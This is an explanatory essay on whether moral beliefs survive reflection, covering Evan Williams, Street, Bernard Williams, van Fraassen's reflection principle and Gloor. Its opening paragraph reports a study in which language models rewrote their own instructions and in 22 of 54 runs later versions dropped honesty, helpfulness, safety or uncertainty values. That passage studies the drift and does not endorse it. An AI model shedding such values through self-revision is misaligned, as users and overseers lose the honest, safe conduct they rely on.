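Language models let researchers study something like rapid, repeated revision of values, which they can't do with people. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) started six models with blank instructions and had each one repeatedly write new instructions for itself, test them in conversations, and either adopt another version or stop. There were 54 runs, some with no goal and some with the goal of becoming better or happier. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most of each model's runs, usually from the first version. But in 22 runs, a later version dropped at least one of four core groups of value words (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that an earlier version had included.

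Stroganov warns that models with stable stated values may not act on them, since the analysis of values covered only the text of the instructions. One model produced 101 versions and kept the shared values throughout, but in a sample of 20 revisions, a blind comparison found no reliable difference between its answers before and after. The values that lasted may also come more from training than from revision. When Stroganov asked the models about their values without any rewriting, each model's answers resembled its own final instructions more than any other model's. The models learned nothing new about the world between versions, so the experiment tests whether values survive repeated rewording more than whether they survive new information.

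### How far is this from full information?

The people in these experiments didn't learn much either. Paxton, Ungar and Greene's participants had one argument and two minutes to think about it, and the students in Riverside had ten pages to read and an hour of discussion. Philosophers have had much more time to reflect, but they don't vividly know what it is like to be a pig on a factory farm, or what would happen if everyone stopped eating meat.

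So we can't simply extend the results to longer reflection or fuller information. Even if an hour changes the mind of one student in seven, seven hours might not change everyone's, because the easily persuaded may have moved already, or the next hour may bring a good reply to Rachels. And if a belief survives two minutes of thought, or thirty years of it, that is only weak evidence that it would survive facts its holder has never encountered. We can't tell from the students who read Rachels whether someone who had read every argument on both sides, and knew exactly what the animals go through, would give up meat for good or go back to eating it with a clear conscience.

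## How firmly should we hold moral beliefs that reflection might change?

A student who has just read Rachels and decided that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong may wonder how sure she should be, since another hour of reading might change her mind back. Some philosophers think we should all have this worry about many more of our moral beliefs than we suppose.

### Most societies have been wrong

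In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) argues that we are in much the same position as the Romans, who crucified people and kept slaves but congratulated themselves on being civilized because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice. He doubts that any past society avoided oppressive discrimination, unnecessary wars and routine torture, and he suspects that many of those responsible sincerely thought they were doing right. His own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are the right ones, his generation is the first to find them obvious, and he thinks it naive to assume that we are so special.

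Williams's second argument rests on probability rather than history. Suppose that, on each of fifteen independent issues, such as abortion, prisons and world poverty, we are 95% sure we aren't making a catastrophic mistake. The chance of making none is then 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Williams considers this figure generous, partly because we could be wrong in opposite directions, for example by punishing criminals much too harshly or much too leniently. But the issues may not be independent. Someone who is right about which beings matter morally is probably right about several issues at once, which raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophic mistake on all fifteen.

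Even if both arguments succeed, we don't have to give up any particular belief. An author may be confident of every sentence in a long book and still expect the book to contain a mistake. Williams mainly recommends that we try to find our mistakes and avoid making them permanent. In 1861, for example, the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which never took effect but would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have turned out to be wrong.

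Some convictions have also grown firmer with reflection. People have argued about slavery for centuries, and slave owners had the money and the motive to find the best possible defense of it. The belief that slavery is wrong is now about as secure as any moral belief we have. Williams's historical argument depends on beliefs like this one, since we could hardly count Roman slavery as evidence of moral error unless we were sure that slavery was wrong. So the argument can't be a reason to doubt all our moral beliefs equally.

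Some people in the past also did much better than their societies. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor mentions Jeremy Bentham, who in the late eighteenth century called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and concern for animals, and defended decriminalizing homosexual acts in an unpublished essay. We may admire Bentham partly because he happened to agree with us, so he is weak evidence that reflection is reliable. But his case suggests that history gives us more reason to doubt beliefs we absorbed from our society than beliefs we have examined.

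### Values with an evolutionary history

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution's influence on our values poses a dilemma for moral realists. She lists judgments that people accept in very different cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that we should repay kindness. She then imagines a creature with reversed judgments, which thinks it should harm its relatives and run off cliffs. Such a creature would have left few descendants, so it is no surprise that we don't think this way. Street asks how this evolutionary influence is related to the independent moral facts that realists believe in.

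Realists can say that natural selection's influence on our values has no relation to moral truth. But then selection has pushed our values around like wind and tides pushing a boat bound for Bermuda, and most of our moral beliefs are probably wrong. Realists can instead say that our ancestors survived partly because they could grasp moral facts. Street thinks this is poor science, since parents who care for their children leave more descendants whether or not they have grasped a moral fact.

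Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the second option, arguing that the three main objections to it are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, instead considers the claim that pain is usually bad. If it is true, evolution led us towards a truth by making us hate pain. If it is false, we may well be wrong about most of morality, and a realist can admit that. Skarsaune concludes that either way, the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had. This seems fair, but it won't reassure a realist who wants to know which of the two situations we are in.

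A third reply, given in the seminar handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), is that the argument would prove too much, because it would defeat realism about reasons for belief as well as realism about reasons for action, and it is hard to accept that what we have reason to *believe* depends on our attitudes. However, the two cases may differ. An ancestor who reasoned badly about where the leopard was would probably have died, so evolution had some tendency to favor good reasoning about leopards.

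Street argues against moral realism, not morality itself. She thinks that if moral truth depends on our attitudes, there is no independent truth for evolution to have led us away from. Someone who accepts her whole argument can be as sure as before that slavery is wrong, though they may have to change their mind about what makes it wrong.

### Can reflection destroy moral knowledge?

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams claimed that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. He was thinking of knowledge that involves *thick concepts*, such as cowardice or infidelity, which both describe an action and evaluate it.

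Imagine a village where everyone believes in family honor and nobody has questioned it. When a man runs away from a duel, the villagers say he has dishonored his family. If they learn that he had a fever and his friends carried him away, they take it back. Their judgments respond to the facts, so Williams is willing to call them knowledge. Then the villagers ask whether a kind of honor that sons must die for is good. If they decide that it isn't, they can no longer sincerely say that the man dishonored his family, although they have learned nothing new about what he did.

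Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, explains that the villagers can still see that they used to have knowledge, much as a historian can understand an outlook without sharing it. Moore compares this to knowing on Friday that the party is today. On Saturday you can no longer make that judgment, but you can see that you were right.

A realist might reply that the villagers never had this knowledge. When they said the man had dishonored his family, they falsely implied that he should have stayed and fought. Williams accepted that this follows if we think of the villagers as trying to discover the truth about values. He preferred to think of their judgments as part of a way of life, which doesn't already contain answers to questions nobody there has asked. Philosophers still disagree about this. Moore first argued against Williams's claim and later defended much of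 it, most recently in *More on Williams on ethical knowledge and reflection* (2023).

Even if Williams is right, reflection doesn't destroy everything. He was sure that some vague and universal beliefs would survive it, such as the belief that one needs a special reason to kill someone. Losing a concept can also strengthen a related conviction. In a slave-owning society, people presumably knew who was whose rightful master. Through reflection, people lost that knowledge and became more certain that nobody is anyone's rightful master.

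Williams also thought there is no way back from reflection. If contented hierarchical societies ever existed, he argued, their charm depends on their not having understood themselves. We could recreate them only by stopping people from asking questions they already know how to ask. The young Siddhartha likewise couldn't have gone back to the palace and been happy in the same way.

### Believing now what you expect to believe later

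Suppose the student, Nadia, is 80% sure that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and is about to take a year-long ethics course. She thinks she is equally likely to finish it 90% sure or 30% sure. How sure should she be today?

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for such cases in 1984, the *reflection principle*. It tells people to treat their future selves as experts:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

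Here A is any claim, P₀ is your confidence now and P₁ is your confidence later. If you suppose that you will later be 30% sure of A, then on that supposition you should be 30% sure of it now. It follows, as Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, explains, that your present confidence should equal your expected future confidence, which is the average of the levels you might reach, weighted by how likely you are to reach them. For Nadia, this is:

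0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

So she should already be only 60% sure. If she stays at 80%, she is ignoring her knowledge that the arguments ahead of her are likely, on the whole, to count against her belief.

Now suppose she expects to finish the course either 90% or 70% sure, with equal chances. The average is 80%, so she can keep her current confidence, even though it is certain to change. Briggs imagines Rational Joe, who knows that he sometimes misjudges evidence but expects to overrate it as much as he underrates it. He has no reason to adjust his beliefs in advance. So we have no reason to hold our moral beliefs less firmly just because reflection would change them, unless we expect it to change them more in one direction than the other.

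The principle does limit how sure we can be of a belief that we might well abandon. If Nadia thinks there is one chance in three that she will end up only 50% sure, she can't be 95% sure now. Even if she were certain to end up 100% sure otherwise, the average would be only 83%. This is one way to apply Evan Williams's historical argument. If a third of the moral beliefs like hers have later come to seem no more likely to be true than false, she is too confident. But it is hard to decide which beliefs are like hers, since the belief that slavery is wrong and the belief that duels are honorable have had very different histories.

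### When your later self is no expert

The principle fails if you have reason to distrust your later self. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, gives the example of someone who is sure that he can't drive safely after ten drinks, but also sure that he will think he can once he has had them. He should not believe it now. Van Fraassen (1995), replying to other critics, noted that they had compared such cases to Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would affect his mind.

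Van Fraassen had defended the principle by showing that anyone who violates it will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Briggs answers that this may reveal only self-doubt, which is different from inconsistency and sometimes justified. In Briggs's version, you have to follow the principle only if you are certain that you will respond rationally to true evidence. If you aren't certain, you should correct for the error you expect:

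P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which you expect your later confidence to be too high, and it is negative if you expect that confidence to be too low. In one of Briggs's examples, a magician can talk you into being certain that he knows how a coin landed. You are now 90% sure that he will know. If he says heads, the chance of heads is 95%, because he would be right half the time even if he were guessing. So D is 0.05, and you should now be only 95% confident in the answer you will later be certain of.

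Nadia can make the same correction. Suppose she thinks that if her confidence falls to 30%, it will be mostly because the lecturer is charming and likes steak, and that her belief would still have a 70% chance of being true. Then D is −0.4 in that case, and her corrected average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 80%, so she can keep her present confidence even though she expects to lose much of it.

Losing evidence has a similar effect. In another of Briggs's cases, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget what you had for dinner. You will then think there is only a 10% chance that it was spaghetti, but that gives you no reason to doubt that you are eating spaghetti now. If Nadia has visited a slaughterhouse, her memory of it may fade, and in ten years she may feel calmer about meat. Full information is vivid, so in this respect she is closer to being fully informed now than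 she would be then.

It is harder to know what to do when a person's standards will change. Briggs imagines an agnostic who may enroll at a university where all the professors think it legitimate to believe things by choice. She expects that she would leave believing in God. If she thinks the university would teach her to notice evidence she now misses, she should take her future belief seriously, but if she thinks it would ruin her judgment, she shouldn't. Changes in our deepest values often raise the same question. The altruist in Carlsmith's example, who knew that a novel would turn him into an egoist, also had to decide whether he would be learning something.

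### If there are no independent moral facts

The anti-realists Street has in mind can make sense of putting a percentage on a moral belief, even if there are no moral facts. On the view she describes, whether you have a reason to do something depends on whether you would judge, in reflective equilibrium, that you have one. Nadia's 80% is then roughly the chance that she would still condemn eating factory-farmed meat after reflecting properly. On this view, her final opinion settles what she has reason to do, as long as she reached it in the right way, whereas for a realist it is only evidence about whether eating meat is wrong.

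But reflection may not lead to a single final opinion. If half of the equally good ways of reflecting would lead her to condemn meat and half would not, she could be 50% sure without being ignorant of anything. Her conclusion would depend on the path her reflection took, and her values would be what Gloor calls *under-defined*.

Evan Williams says that moral non-realism would avoid his argument, because a society would have no objective morality to violate. That is true of his argument as he states it, but anti-realists can still make serious mistakes. If a slave owner would have been horrified by slavery had he fully understood the lives of the people he owned, he was wrong by a standard that he himself would have accepted. Gloor, an anti-realist, describes these as mistakes about our *idealized values*, the ones we would have if we were perfectly wise and informed.

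One response is to defer to the values we would hold after reflection and treat our present moral opinions as provisional. Gloor describes a pleasant setting for this reflection, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser who knows every school of philosophy. You could run copies of your younger self to see what they would value after reading the same books in a different order.

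But you would have to make many decisions before you could start. If you reflected alone, loneliness might affect the result, and if you brought friends, you might come to share their values out of sympathy. You would also have to decide whether to alter your mind and when to stop. Gloor asks why we aren't qualified to settle some moral questions now if we are qualified to make these choices. We have much more experience of moral questions than of running experiments on copies of ourselves. The alternative to deferring is to form *convictions*, opinions we protect from changes we wouldn't endorse.

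In a comment on Gloor's essay, Wei Dai asks how it can be safe to form moral convictions while we are so confused about things like consciousness. He also asks what, short of refusing to listen, would keep him from changing his mind when he heard a good argument. Gloor replies that people with convictions can still listen, and that having a conviction only means being very confident you won't change your mind. Gloor would also put off deciding about consciousness, but thinks some people understand other questions well enough to decide them now, such as how much of their lives to devote to helping others.

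Anyone who protects a conviction needs to distinguish moral insight from a failure to preserve their goals. Gloor imagines candy so delicious that people would give up all their other values to eat more of it. They might feel convinced by an argument for a candy-based morality, while everyone else could see that something had gone wrong. Anti-realists can't say that the candy eaters have lost sight of the moral facts, so they have to rely on their own standards for changing their minds. Gloor wouldn't much mind coming to like beetroot through peer pressure, but would consider it a tragedy to change a moral conviction that way. If Nadia feels the same about her beliefs, she should welcome a change that comes from learning how pigs live and resist one that comes from wanting to fit in. The distinction blurs only if her standards for changing her mind change too.

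Disagreement is also less worrying for an anti-realist. Gloor compares morality to athletic fitness. A marathon runner knows that sprinters train for something else, but this is no reason to stop running marathons. An anti-realist still has to understand the alternatives, and Gloor suggests being able to explain opposing views well enough to pass for someone who holds them. Bernard Williams thought we can't just decide to have a conviction, because it must in some sense come to us. He preferred to speak of *confidence*, which depends partly on the society one lives in, and he hoped people could be confident of their values without trying to impose them on distant generations.

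### What discontent does to values

A reformer who has campaigned against cruel prisons for forty years can ease his discontent by changing the prisons, changing his mind about them, or thinking about them less. Changing the prisons is by far the hardest. If he fails for long enough, he may start telling himself that the prisons aren't so bad.

A discontented person's values are less durable than a contented person's because discontent gives people a reason to reconsider their values, largely regardless of whether those values are sound. The Romans had little reason to reconsider slavery because they were pleased with their civilization. A reformer who is unhappy with his society has constant reason to reconsider his values, even if they are right.

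When he notices he is beginning to mind the prisons less, he should ask why. If he has read good evidence that prisoners are now treated decently, he should let his opinion change. If he is only tired, he is more like Maher's driver, and his new opinion reflects his own state rather than the state of the prisons. If he would still be delighted to see the prisons reformed tomorrow, he has probably only adapted to failure. He might then prepare, as Ulysses did, for the times when he can't trust himself, perhaps by writing down his reasons or asking a less tired colleague to argue with him.

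Resisting every change that starts with discontent would be a mistake. Suppose a gay man grows up believing that homosexuality is wrong, and is miserable about his own desires for years. Eventually he examines the reasons for the belief and finds them bad. His misery led him to examine them, but they would have been just as bad if he had been happy. Discontent can be a good reason to re-examine a value without being a reason to reach any particular conclusion.

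Turning one's attention elsewhere is often harmless. A reformer who doesn't read prisoners' letters on Sundays may last longer in the job, and he keeps his values. But a fully informed agent can't do this, because it is always vividly aware of the facts. It has to change the world, change its values or remain discontented. It may therefore be under more pressure than we are to change its values, unless it is much better at putting up with discontent.

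Changing the world seems the best response, but urgency can lead people to do things they will regret. Evan Williams thinks ending an unknown moral catastrophe could justify sacrifices on the scale of a war. He is willing to consider less privacy, or less medical effort to relieve the suffering of the old and dying, but admits such measures might be wrong.

Reflecting somewhere calm might avoid these pressures, but Gloor points out that nobody needs rescuing in the mansion by the lake. Some people devote their lives to helping others because they feel desperate about how many problems there are, and without that feeling they might choose values more suited to writing a novel. It isn't obvious that the choice they made when calm would be better. We have more reason to trust a belief if it survives in both the mansion and the prison than if it survives in only one of them.

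### Which beliefs to hold most firmly

A moral belief is safer to hold firmly if it depends on few factual assumptions. If an argument needs five independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 59%. People who defended slavery usually relied on several doubtful claims, for example about enslaved people's abilities or God's intentions. Opponents needed little more than the fact that enslaved people could suffer and wanted to be free.

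A belief is also safer if people reach it from many starting points. Priya and Quentin disagree about the man on the bridge, but both would probably condemn slavery, Priya because of the misery it causes and Quentin because of how it treats each person. A new argument against one of their principles would leave the other person's reason intact.

Street's list complicates this, since people in different cultures may agree only because they share an evolutionary history. Nearly everyone thinks we owe more to our own children than to strangers, but natural selection would have produced that belief whether or not it was true. Such agreement is therefore weaker evidence for a realist than it looks. The common cause matters less for an anti-realist, because the agreement still suggests that the belief would survive many different ways of reflecting.

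People can also agree on a moral belief because it benefits somebody powerful. Bernard Williams recommends asking whether people accepted a justification of a hierarchy only because of the power it was supposed to justify. The belief that masters are naturally superior does badly on this test. The belief that slavery is wrong does better, because many people came to accept it even though they profited from slavery.

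The beliefs that do best by these standards tend to be vague. Nadia can be very sure that it is bad for a pig to suffer, because that depends on little more than whether pigs can feel pain. She should be less sure that buying pork is wrong, because that also depends on what her purchases do and how much her own enjoyment counts. She should be much less sure how many pigs' suffering would be as bad as one child's, since even a long ethics course may not give her an answer.
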